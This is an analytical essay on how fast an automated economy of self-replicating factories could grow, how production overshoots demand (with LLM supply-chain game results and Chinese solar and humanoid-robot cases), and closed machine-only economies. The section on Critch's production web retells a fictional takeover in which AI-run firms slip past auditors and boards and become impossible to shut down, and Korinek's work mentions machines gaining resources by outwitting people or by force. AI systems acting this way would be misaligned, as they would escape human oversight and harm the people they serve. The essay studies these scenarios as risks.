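Tables for other rich countries give similar results. With free labour and equipment used as intensively as it is now, 16 of the 18 countries Binder compares would double in 1.0 to 1.8 years. He sets aside the other two, Ireland and the United Kingdom, because of problems with their data.

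In an economy growing this fast, construction and machinery go from about 6 per cent of output to 37, while robots and data centres together make up only about 2. This is why the economy in Binder's figures takes about a year to double, even though a $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of $30-an-hour labour pays for itself in six weeks. The payback time is useful to someone deciding whether to buy a robot, but doubling the economy also requires twice as many steelworks and power stations, which take much longer to pay for themselves. Forethought's second estimate starts from a payback time, which is a good reason to trust it less.

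Binder's August essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the most recent of these estimates, again a doubling time of about one year, or 20 months if people consume half the output. The essay also says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his tables from May, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if equipment is used as intensively as it is now.

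Binder's shortest doubling times, in Part 3, are four to eight months. For these, Binder considers only production methods that exist now or existed in the past, but chooses the ones that suit an economy where labour costs almost nothing. Such an economy would need no offices or driver's cabs. It would build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because when the stock of machines doubles every year, a machine designed to last 30 years is a negligible part of it for most of that time. It might also return to the methods of 1947, when a steel mill used more workers and less machinery for each ton of steel. Binder is most confident about the offices and less confident about the other changes.

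Construction delays prevent the figure from falling much further. Suppose machines can produce their own value *r* times a year, but everything they make takes *τ* years to start work. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gτ*).

With a delay of one year, machines that produce their own value each year double in about 15 months. Machines ten times as productive double in just under five months, and machines a hundred times as productive still take two and a half months.

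### The slow first years

These speeds assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and reaching that mix takes time. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the automated industries as a separate sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a steady flow of investment from the existing economy. The outside investment affects how soon the sector becomes large but not how fast it eventually grows. Doubling that investment doubles the sector's size at every date, so the sector reaches a given size about one doubling time sooner.

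In Binder's model of the changeover, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates a similar pace if car factories were converted to make robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing some 135 billion kilograms in total. Half that capacity by weight could produce more than 800 million 80-kilogram robots a year, and Todd thinks the switch could take under five years. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled annually. One commenter thought cars were the wrong comparison because robots have many more joints with much finer tolerances, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

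Humanoid production is growing faster than that now, doubling every six months according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, but the base is tiny and people still build the robots. One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to the first 100 million to a billion cost-effective robots. That could be true even if Binder is right about the doubling time, because output has to double nearly 16 times to grow from 16,000 a year, about what Epoch AI estimates for 2025, to a billion.

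### Getting faster with practice

Forethought expects the doubling time to shrink as the machines multiply. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. If robots and factories cost half as much to make, the same output buys twice as many of them, so the growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar could not find trustworthy data for robots, so they collected figures from other industries. Production has to double 1 to 2.5 times to halve the cost of computer hardware and similar goods, 2 to 10 times in energy, and 3 times across the whole economy. They conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Todd assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent each time production doubles, so halving them takes about three doublings. His range is 5 to 40 per cent,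 and at 5 per cent, halving costs takes more than 13 doublings.

Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The total never passes six years, so the rule would produce an unlimited number of robots by then and must fail sooner. Forethought's extrapolation, which runs until the robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth, gives a final doubling time of a few days on the slowest curve and less than a second on the fastest.

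Halving the price of robots would hardly change the growth rate of Binder's fastest-growing economy, because robots are about 1 per cent of its output. For growth to speed up much, buildings, machine tools and power stations would have to get cheaper too. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment whose costs fall more slowly could hold back the rest.

Binder calculated the same maximum growth rate from older American input-output tables and found that it has more than halved since 1947, even with labour treated as free. Over those decades, companies usually saved labour by adding machinery, so each unit of output came to need more capital. If labour were nearly free, companies would have good reason to save capital instead. But the cost reductions in Forethought's table come from a period when companies were often using more capital to save labour, so they don't show how quickly capital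 requirements would fall.

AI might also speed up invention. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that it could bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that explosive industrial growth would likely follow. Their figure is for the pace of invention, not the doubling time of factories. They also expect smaller gains where research depends on slow or expensive experiments. Much of manufacturing depends on such experiments. For example, someone has to run a new bearing for years to find out whether it lasts that long.

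### Flies, rats and the weight of a factory

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought use animals with brains to estimate the maximum speed at which self-replicating machines might multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar exclude them as too simple to build complex machines. They conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could double.

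Fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that something with a brain can multiply at least that fast. This doesn't rule out faster doubling, so animals don't set an upper bound on how fast the machines could multiply.

Flies and rats may be a poor guide to how fast factories could multiply. They eat food that other organisms have already made, which is like starting with refined materials and ready-made parts, while a factory with high closure has to start with much rawer materials. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a closer match because it lives on sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals, and can also double within days. But it has no brain and makes only more duckweed. No single organism combines the speed, self-sufficiency and ability to make other things that the argument requires. Organisms also build their bodies from molecules inside tiny cells, whereas a factory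 rolls steel and pours concrete.

Size matters because larger things generally take longer to copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle plotted the copying times of 126 species and nine real or proposed machines, whose masses span nearly 20 orders of magnitude. They fitted the line

*t* = 1.78 × 10⁷ × *M*^(1/4),

where *t* is the copying time in seconds and *M* the mass in kilograms. On this line, something 16 times as heavy takes twice as long. A one-milligram insect should take about six and a half days, close to the week that a fruit fly needs to grow from egg to adult. NASA's 100-ton lunar factory should take ten years.

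The NASA team assumed that its lunar factory would copy itself in one year, while the line predicts about ten. Over a decade, the team's figure gives a thousandfold increase and the line's gives a single doubling. Freitas and Merkle describe the factory as close to the line, and a factor of ten does look small on a chart with such an enormous range. Two other proposals also miss the line, in opposite directions. A 443-ton space probe has a planned copying time of 54 years, but the line predicts about 15. A 20-kilogram desert machine is planned to copy itself in under five months, but the line predicts about 14 months. The designers' copying times for all three machines are only targets.

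Freitas and Merkle say that whether the biological law applies to machines still needs to be investigated. Biologists derive the fourth root from the branching networks that carry food and oxygen through a body, but engines and motors follow a cube root. Copying time also depends on how many parts the machine has and how much of the work its surroundings do. The law fails badly for large systems. For a set of machines weighing a billion tons, the formula gives a copying time of more than 500 years, but the world's industry, which is certainly heavier, doubles its output every few decades.

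Smaller machines may still tend to copy themselves faster. A reader of Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a human-staffed machine shop could copy itself in about a year, and that the time would fall to about five weeks if the shop ran day and night, used shorter-lived equipment and shrank to a fifth of its normal size. Most industrial processes run faster in miniature because parts have less distance to travel, though ovens and electric motors don't scale down as well. The miniature economy would then have to build full-sized goods. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar argument for nanotechnology, the last stage of growth in their account, in which microscopic machines would assemble things on a very small scale. A doubling time of days is more plausible for such machines than for a plant like the one in Liuzhou.

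### Scarce materials and slow inputs

If robots make labour abundant while land, ore and equipment stay scarce, robot owners will bid up the prices of those inputs, and a calculation that uses today's prices will overestimate how fast robots can multiply. Davidson and Hadshar reply that their estimate already covers materials, because it is based on how long the existing equipment would take both to mine what it needs and to build its own replacement. They add that rising prices have always led people to find new deposits, use less or switch to substitutes.

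The reply is only partly convincing, because its figures cover manufacturing but not mining. Binder's tables cover both. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, after the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need two to three times as much equipment per ton, and iron mines need about one and a half times as much. These increases lower the growth rate only slightly, from 0.79 a year to about 0.77. Oil is a harder problem, and switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from under a year to roughly a year and a half.

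The more serious difficulty is that a whole economy, like a single factory that relies on imported parts, may need some input it can't expand quickly. Jones and Tonetti, in a model of how automation affects economic growth, treat production as a set of tasks that complement each other. In the extreme case, where nothing can substitute for a missing input, the slowest-growing input eventually determines how fast total output can grow.

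Binder answers that labour would take longer to run short than it seems. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, so production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. He thinks AI would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. But 20-fold growth is just over four doublings, which takes between four and five years at his own rate. After that, his argument depends on his expectation that AI will have automated those tasks, which his tables can't test.

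Workers can move to where they are needed, but machines for making advanced chips can't be converted from other equipment. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip production could become the bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips require only a small part of all equipment, so the economy could make up for slow delivery by building more chip factories at once. He added that he had not investigated this in detail and that there might be a bottleneck within one of the larger industries in his tables. The tables measure inputs in dollars, which is no better than mass as a guide to how hard a part is to replace.

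Slow construction alone doesn't cap growth. A mine takes about three years to build, but an economy that doubles every year can still have enough ore if each year it starts enough mines to supply the industry it will have three years later. That industry will be eight times its present size.

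## How production overshoots demand

An economy that starts its mines years ahead can produce too much if demand stops growing in the meantime. The machines keep multiplying until someone notices, decides to stop and cancels the work. Ordinary manufacturers have the same problem at lower speeds, so their record shows how well the usual stopping signals work.

### What stops an ordinary factory

A factory that makes more than it can sell fills its warehouses with unsold stock, which ties up the money it spent on materials and wages. To clear the stock it cuts prices, and its competitors cut theirs. If the losses continue, banks and investors stop lending, suppliers want payment in advance, and eventually the firm can't pay its bills and closes.

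Some manufacturers, most famously Toyota with its kanban cards, use a "pull" system to avoid building up stock. Each workshop makes another batch only after the next workshop has taken the previous one, and the last workshop waits for a customer. When customers stop buying, the shelves stay full and each workshop stops in turn.

All of these signals can fail without any AI system misbehaving. For example, unsold stock may be held where the factory doesn't track it. If a factory ships a hundred robots to dealers, its records show a hundred sales, even if the dealers have sold only ten.

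Falling prices discourage new factories much sooner than they close existing ones. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to make, including $10,000 for its share of the cost of building the factory. At a price of $45,000, the owner regrets building the factory, but each robot still brings in $5,000 more than the other $40,000 spent on making it, so closing would increase the owner's loss.

A shortage of credit stops only the firms that need to borrow, so a firm with large savings, patient investors or government backing can keep producing.

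A pull system controls how much existing factories make. Owners still have to use forecasts to decide whether to build new ones, because few customers will wait the year or two it takes to build a factory. The system also counts every purchase as demand, even when a wholesaler is just filling a warehouse.

### The bullwhip effect

Changes in how much customers buy tend to grow as orders pass from shops to wholesalers to factories. This is called the bullwhip effect, and firms keeping some stock is enough to cause it.

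Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a distributor each keep two weeks' worth of sales in stock, and deliveries are immediate. Customers have been buying 100 robots a week and now buy 110. The shop orders 110 to replace what it sold, plus 20 to bring its stock up to two weeks of the new sales, for a total of 130. The wholesaler's sales therefore rise from 100 to 130, so it orders 130 plus 60, or 190. By the same rule, the distributor orders 370 from the factory. Customers' purchases have risen by 10 per cent and orders to the factory by 270 per cent. A week later the shop orders 110, the wholesaler 70 and the distributor nothing.

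Delays make the swings worse, as students have learned since the 1960s by playing the beer distribution game. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next one up the chain, and pays for holding stock and for filling orders late. Shipments typically take two weeks to arrive, the players can't talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the standard version, customers buy four units a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

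Demand changes only once, but the orders swing wildly. Many players forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received, so they order again to cover the same shortage. When all of it arrives, they have far too much and stop ordering, which leaves the players further up the chain with unwanted stock. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts an experiment in which Croson and Donohue let players see one another's stocks, which reduced the bullwhip effect but did not remove it.

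### AI agents in the beer game

Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to an agent running on a language model and had each set of agents play the same 25-week game 30 times. They compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 students from 12 Georgia Tech classes.

| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation, as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
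| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues found that the newer models had lower average costs than the students, by 33 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 77 per cent for Qwen. These percentages can only be approximate, because they imply two different student averages (about 5,900 and 6,900). The older GPT-4o mini's costs were roughly twice the students'. Some runs were much worse than the average, though, and GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average.

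The most useful test for studying overshoot kept customer demand at four units every week. The Qwen agents' orders still varied from run to run, slightly at the retailer and much more further up the chain, and the variation grew as the weeks passed. So the agents could generate swings without any change in demand. Long and colleagues attribute this to errors much like those of human players, such as overreacting to late orders and neglecting beer already on its way. Having the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, which suggests that the cause was a poor ordering policy and not just chance.

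When each agent had a fixed budget, much like an ordinary firm's credit limit, costs fell by 41 per cent for Llama, 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and only 3 per cent for Qwen. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week cut costs by 7 to 25 per cent for these three models. The more advanced models did worse when they were also given five weeks of sales history and an analysis of it.

Training on simulated games worked best, but only when it pooled experience from all four roles. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each role on its own costs, extreme orders persisted. Separate training is more realistic for a supply chain of independent firms, which might not share their costs with one another.

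*AIM-Bench* (2025) also found significant biases in most of the language models it tested. It put them in charge of stock, as agents, in five settings with uncertain demand, delivery times and trading partners. The biases it looked for include the bullwhip effect and adjusting orders toward the latest sales figure.

These results don't show that AI agents would manage stock worse than people do, because the models tested are small or older and each generation improves greatly on the last. The beer game also leaves out construction, since its factory never has to build another factory to brew more.

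### The delay formula

In an economy of self-replicating factories, an excessive order can lead to more factories, each able to build others, whereas in the beer game, a supply-chain simulation, it leads to excess stock.

Let *S* be the number of factories that exactly meets demand, and let the number double every *T*. At a time *t* after reaching *S*, there are *S* × 2^(*t*/*T*) factories. If the signal to stop takes effect after a delay *d*, growth ends at *S* × 2^(*d*/*T*), so

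overshoot factor = 2^(*d*/*T*).

A factor of 1 means no overshoot, and a factor of 2 means twice as many factories as people need.

| Delay | Doubling in 2 years | Doubling in 1 year | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 8 |
| 1 year | 1.41 | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A three-month delay therefore produces 19 per cent too many factories if they double every year, and eight times as many as needed if they double every month. Most estimates of the doubling time for an automated economy lie between four months and a few years, so the last column is a warning about much faster technology, not a forecast. The overshoot depends only on the ratio of *d* to *T*. If factories copy themselves ten times faster, the stop signal has to arrive and take effect ten times faster to keep the overshoot from growing.

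The delay runs from when production meets demand to when the last new factory opens. Collecting sales figures and convincing managers that they are right both take time, though AI could shorten both steps. Construction is harder to shorten. If a factory takes a year to build and nobody cancels half-built ones, the delay is at least a year, even if managers know immediately that demand has been met.

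A planner could avoid the overshoot by stopping early, but that is a hard decision to make. With a one-month doubling time and a three-month delay, the planner has to stop when the factories meet one-eighth of demand. At that point most customers are still waiting, prices are probably high, and all the usual reasons to build more still apply.

The formula assumes that demand has levelled off and that growth continues at full speed until it stops. If demand is doubling every *D*, the overshoot factor falls to 2^(*d*/*T* − *d*/*D*). Shortages of imported parts or a gradual slowdown would also reduce it. Lower prices can raise demand and absorb some of the surplus, because more people can then afford the product.

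A large overshoot also lasts much longer. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year and nobody replaces it, a 19 per cent excess disappears in under two years, while an eightfold excess takes about 20.

### Solar manufacturing in China

Chinese solar manufacturers have kept producing despite several of the signals that usually stop production. Soha's *Lỗ hai năm liên tiếp, giá bán rớt một nửa* (2026) dates the expansion to about 2022, when high energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine led panel makers to expect more demand. Supply then grew much faster than demand. By June 2026, panels sold for about 11 US cents per watt, less than half their price around 2022, and most of the companies had been losing money since 2024. Yet panel output did not fall until the first half of 2026, when it dropped 35 per cent.

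That is a delay of roughly two years between widespread losses and a fall in output. An industry that doubled its capacity every year and took two years to respond would end up with four times what it needed.

Soha reports that makers were reluctant to give up surplus capacity for fear of losing market share. Each would benefit if the others closed, so each had a reason to keep its own capacity. Demand in 2025 was also a misleading signal, because developers hurried to install panels before a change in the prices paid for solar power. Installations in China then fell by 66 per cent in the first half of 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Top Chinese PV players’ combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026*, reports that LONGi, one of the largest makers, named the earlier rush as one cause of the decline.

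Daqo New Energy (2026) is one of the main producers of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels. In the second quarter of 2026 it made 43,675 tonnes and sold 15,190. It received $4.04 a kilogram, less than its cash cost of $4.57, which excludes the cost of the plant. The unsold stock and the low price were both reasons to cut output, but in the third quarter Daqo raised it by 22 per cent, to 53,469 tonnes, while the price was still below its cash cost.

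Daqo could afford this. It had $2.06 billion in cash and similar reserves at the end of the third quarter, up from the start of the quarter, partly because it sold much more of what it made. Excluding interest, tax and depreciation, it lost $9.2 million in the quarter, a rate its reserves could cover for more than 50 years. Higher output may also have made sense for Daqo because its cash cost per kilogram fell as production rose, but it added to the industry's glut. Hammer (2026), in *54 Prozent weniger Zubau*, reports that polysilicon stocks reached a record 600,000 tonnes in August, enough for more than six months of the world's wafer production.

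Producers did eventually cut output. pv magazine's *Outcome pending on polysilicon action* (2026) reports that Chinese polysilicon output fell from 120,400 tonnes in September to about 105,000 in October, and industry sources expected about 80,000 a month over the winter. But output had risen for three months in a row before the October drop, even though stocks were already very large. The cuts were also partly a response to government pressure, not only to losses.

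### Humanoid robots since the November 2025 warning

In November 2025 China's top economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that humanoid robots could go the same way. TecnoAndroid's *Cina, la corsa ai robot umanoidi rischia di trasformarsi in una bolla* reports the agency's concern that more than 150 companies were in the business, many of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and that too many of their robots were alike. The agency wanted companies to balance growth against the risk of a bubble, not to stop growing.

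Companies have kept expanding. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, 2026) describes a Beijing plant that the parts supplier Lingyi iTech opened in May 2026, four months after planning began. The plant is meant to make 10,000 robots a year at first and 500,000 a year by 2030. Bank of America expects global sales of 1.2 million in 2030, so the plant's target is more than 40 per cent of expected sales. *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's planning agency again warned against a "herd-like rush" in August.

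Sales are growing quickly too, though more slowly than the industry hoped. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027* (2026) reports that another research firm, GGII, forecasts Chinese companies will ship just over 50,000 this year, compared with the more than 60,000 expected at the start of the year. In July a Chinese official expected the country to build more than 100,000. These figures probably cover different machines, but if they covered the same ones, about half the robots would be left over.

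Much of the demand for humanoid robots in China comes from the state. Reuters found that Chinese governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. VietTimes' *Robot hình người Trung Quốc bị nghi “thổi phồng” doanh thu* (2026) cites a Chinese review of 30 tenders in which state-owned companies paid 74 per cent of the total. Their share of the whole market is probably lower, because private buyers seldom hold public tenders.

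VietTimes also describes a more worrying arrangement, in which a local government and a robot maker set up a data-collection centre that then buys the maker's robots. The maker provides 10 or 20 per cent of the centre's capital. These sales are a poor guide to demand, because the maker helps fund the buyer. If the centre spent all its capital on the maker's robots, the maker would record at least five yuan of sales for every yuan it put in.

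The leading companies' results are some evidence against a glut. Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than triple that of a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its rival AgiBot says it builds to orders and does not pile up stock to inflate its production figures. Prices are falling, but cheaper parts could explain some of that. The evidence better supports the planning agency's worry about too many companies and too much planned capacity than a claim that warehouses are full of unsold humanoids.

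### UBTECH's 921 robots

UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou looks like a clear case of overcapacity. The company sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 1,842 a year at that rate. The plant, which makes mainly industrial models, has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 a year, over five times current sales.

Of the 16,123 humanoids that UBTECH reported, 15,202 were smaller models, according to HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026), so the total makes the gap look smaller than it is. Counterpoint ranks UBTECH fourth in the world, behind companies that sold far fewer than 16,000, so it seems to leave out most of the smaller models.

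The comparison doesn't prove a glut, because UBTECH can run the plant below capacity. The sales also came before the plant opened in September, so limited production may have held them back. Gasgoo reports that they grew by 1,946.7 per cent in a year, which means that UBTECH sold only about 45 full-size robots in the first half of 2025. Sales would have to double two and a half more times to match the plant's capacity. HK01 also reports that several product lines are due to start deliveries in the second half of 2026.

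UBTECH also doesn't yet seem to be selling below the cost of production, whereas Daqo had a negative gross margin. Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026) gives UBTECH's gross margin across all products as 44.7 per cent, although other expenses left the company with a net loss of 339 million yuan.

The size of the market is a better reason for doubt. Khaama Press reports that analysts question whether the world can absorb 10,000 humanoids a year. The industry already sells far more than that, but most are small. The Business Times' *‘How many will survive?’* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that half-size models could make up about 70 per cent of shipments this year. Out of a world total of 50,000 to 60,000, that would leave 15,000 to 18,000 larger robots. UBTECH would need more than half of those sales to fill its plant. Unsold robots, or a long period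 at low output, would be much stronger evidence of a glut than the company's sales before the plant opened.

### What losses can and can't stop

Losses do drive some companies out of business. BAQ.kz's *Танцуют, но не работают* (2026) relays Chinese reports that more than 20 of China's robot makers went bankrupt, went into liquidation or shut product lines between February 2025 and September 2026. One of them, Yinghe Robotics, was once worth $500 million and had local state bodies among its shareholders, so official backing doesn't guarantee survival. Soha reports that more than 40 solar companies have gone bankrupt, been bought or left the stock exchange since 2024.

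A factory may survive its owner's bankruptcy. A new owner who buys it cheaply doesn't have to recover the original construction cost, and so can make money at prices that ruined the previous owner. Losses do more to prevent new factories than to close existing ones, because few lenders will pay for new capacity in an industry that can't sell what it already makes.

A subsidy can also remove the restraint that losses place on production. If a firm loses $5,000 on each robot and a government covers the loss, the firm has no financial reason to stop. But the subsidy's annual cost grows with output, from $50 million at 10,000 robots a year to about $51 billion after ten doublings of output. A government that pays in money would probably end the subsidy long before the robots ran out of materials.

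Self-replicating factories could weaken the effect of losses further. Losses stop a company when it can no longer pay its workers, suppliers and lenders, but a factory with high closure has few such bills. If it digs its own ore, generates its own power and employs nobody, it can build the next copy without selling anything. An owner who wanted a profit would still stop copying, because the machines could be making something people would buy. An owner who cared only about having more factories, such as a government preparing for war, wouldn't have that reason to stop. Outsiders could then apply financial pressure only through what the factory still had to buy, such as chips.

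## How machines can become the customers

A self-replicating factory that can't make its own chips has to earn the money to buy them, but the money can come from other machine-run firms instead of people. Suppose four such firms trade like this over a year:

| Firm | Sells | Buys |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | $100m of ore to the parts maker | $60m of robots, $40m of power |
| Parts maker | $200m of parts to the robot maker | $100m of ore, $60m of robots, $40m of power |
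| Robot maker | $220m of robots to the other three | $200m of parts, $20m of power |
| Power firm | $100m of power to the other three | $100m of robots |

Every firm covers its costs and every product has a buyer. If the firms buy more robots than wear out, all four can make more next year, and each will need more from the others.

The four firms form a closed production loop because they sell nothing to households and pay no wages, dividends or taxes, so nothing they make reaches people. An ordinary iron mine today also sells nothing to households, but some of its ore ends up in their cars and kitchens. If the owners of the mine in the loop took out $10 million a year to spend on houses, the mine would buy $10 million less from the other firms, and builders would have $10 million more to spend on making homes.

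### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a loop like this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) and called it the production web. His account is fiction, and its first version goes roughly as follows:

1. Software companies sell AI "management assistants" that recommend profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do almost their whole job.
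2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the rest feel strong pressure to do it.
3. Automated companies negotiate faster. A small economy grows up among those in materials, property, construction and utilities, together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. In time this group needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. Software and robots replace nearly all the group's workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become plentiful and very cheap.
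5. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Even the boards of directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Competition law is little help, because it looks for harm to consumers and consumers are getting bargains.
6. When the companies no longer need people's goodwill, less and less of what they do benefits people. By then people depend on them too heavily to shut them down, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out.

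Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and then with banks that keep up by automating themselves. In the banking version, some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Every version ends the same way because, Critch argues, competition removes slow producers whoever they are, so it doesn't matter which company or AI system takes which step. He concludes that correcting one company or one AI system would not be enough.

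In Critch's fastest version, factories build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day, which gives a doubling time of nine hours at most. Binder estimated a doubling time of about a year for an automated economy, so Critch's version needs far more advanced machines than Binder's. Critch takes no position on how fast the events in his story could really happen.

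Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, use the production web as an example of harm for which no single group is responsible. They point out that production without people already exists in nature: an algal bloom feeds on sunlight and seawater, and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect. In their version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, goals that the software learned by imitating business leaders.

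They also argue that competition closes the loop by pushing companies to automate internally, and then to prefer automated trading partners, which complete deals faster. This is plausible, because a company that can agree a contract in a second loses time whenever it waits a week for somebody's signature. But a preference for fast suppliers doesn't stop a company selling to slow customers who can pay. For the loop to close, people must also run out of money or lose the ability to direct it. Both versions of the story mention severance or retirement packages, but neither follows the companies' profits to their owners.

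### Korinek's machine economy

In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek works out what an economy without human customers would look like. He treats people and machines alike. Both supply labour, and both absorb resources that maintain them, improve them or make more of them. Economists normally call this consumption when a person buys food and investment when a firm repairs a robot, but Korinek calls both absorption.

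In the simplest case, output depends on land (or energy, or anything else in fixed supply) and on the combined labour of people and machines:

*Y* = *T*^α × (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1 − α).

Here *T* is land, *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the amounts of human and machine labour, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivities. The exponent α is land's share of output. Each population grows if its members absorb more than they need for upkeep and shrinks if they absorb less. Because land is fixed, growth eventually stops, as in Thomas Malthus's theory of human population.

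In this economy, people gain from machines only if a machine produces more than 1/(1 − α) times as much per unit of upkeep as a person, where α is land's share of output. Machines need this advantage because every extra worker has to share the same land. If land takes a quarter of output, a machine has to produce over a third more per unit of upkeep than a person. Above that level, machines can support a larger human population than people could support alone.

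Who benefits then depends on ownership. At one extreme, people own all the land, and machines receive only enough for their upkeep. Korinek notes that resources would go to the same places whether these machines were described as property or as "emancipated but broke". At the other extreme, machines own the land and produce only for machines. This economy still works, so Korinek rejects as a fallacy the idea that an economy needs people to provide demand. A buyer has to be able to pay for what it buys and use it, and a robot firm that needs steel can do both.

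If machines keep getting more productive, human wages and numbers fall towards zero in his model unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, so people keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the land and other fixed resources that people need to produce what they consume.
- Machines need something that only human labour can provide.

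The second condition looks hard to meet, since solar panels can cover fields that would otherwise grow food. The third treats human labour as equivalent to an imported part, and it fails once AI units can do everything. That leaves property rights, which machines could also gain. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, slides from later the same year, Korinek suggests that machines might save more patiently than people and earn more, or might obtain resources outside the market by outwitting people or using force.

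In a more recent lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek repeated the main point that an economy can run without people as workers or customers. He added that he didn't think people wanted that. His model shows that a machine-only economy is possible, but not how likely the present economy is to become one, because it takes the starting distribution of property as given.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models trade among people and AI agents of different abilities, and concludes that in any equilibrium the more powerful agents bring no economic benefit to people or to weaker agents. This could happen, for example, if powerful machines buy nothing from people, who can then buy from the machines only until their savings run out. But output can still reach people without trade, because owners can collect dividends and governments can collect taxes from firms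 that buy nothing from people.

### Reinvestment that pays people back

An economy that puts nearly all its output into more machines may look like a closed loop and still benefit people greatly. Suppose robots do all the work, the economy's capital (its machines and buildings) is worth twice its yearly output, and a tenth of that capital wears out each year. If output is 100, capital is 200, and 20 of it wears out each year. If the economy reinvests 20 per cent of its output, it replaces what wears out and stays the same size, and people consume the other 80.

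Now suppose the reinvestment share rises to 90 per cent. The growth rate becomes 0.9/2 − 0.1, or 35 per cent a year, and people's consumption drops at once from 80 to 10. With continuous growth, the following years look like this:

| Year | Output | People's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 286 | 29 |
| 6 | 817 | 82 |
| 10 | 3,312 | 331 |

People pass their old level of consumption after ln 8 ÷ 0.35 years, or about six. It takes them nine and a half years to make up everything they went without. If in year ten they cut reinvestment back to 20 per cent, they could consume about 2,650 a year, which is 33 times what they started with. (In practice they would have to wait while factories that made machine tools switched to making things people use.)

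A closed loop could produce the same figures for the first few years. The figures would differ later, either because nobody could cut reinvestment or because people's share of output would keep falling. If their share fell as fast as output grew, they would receive 10 a year forever, an eighth of what they used to have, however large the economy became. A reinvestment share of 90 per cent is therefore weak evidence by itself of whom the machines serve. It matters more who can lower that share and who would get the output if they did.

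*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes a scenario of this second kind. Growth accelerates, but AI takes all the gains from the acceleration. The human economy continues alongside the AI economy, perhaps with fairly little inequality among people, but its share of the total shrinks towards zero.

### Do owners still decide?

If people own the mine, the robot maker and the power firm, they can take the profits and spend them whenever they like. On this view, a closed loop is only a long chain of investment that always ends with human consumers or owners.

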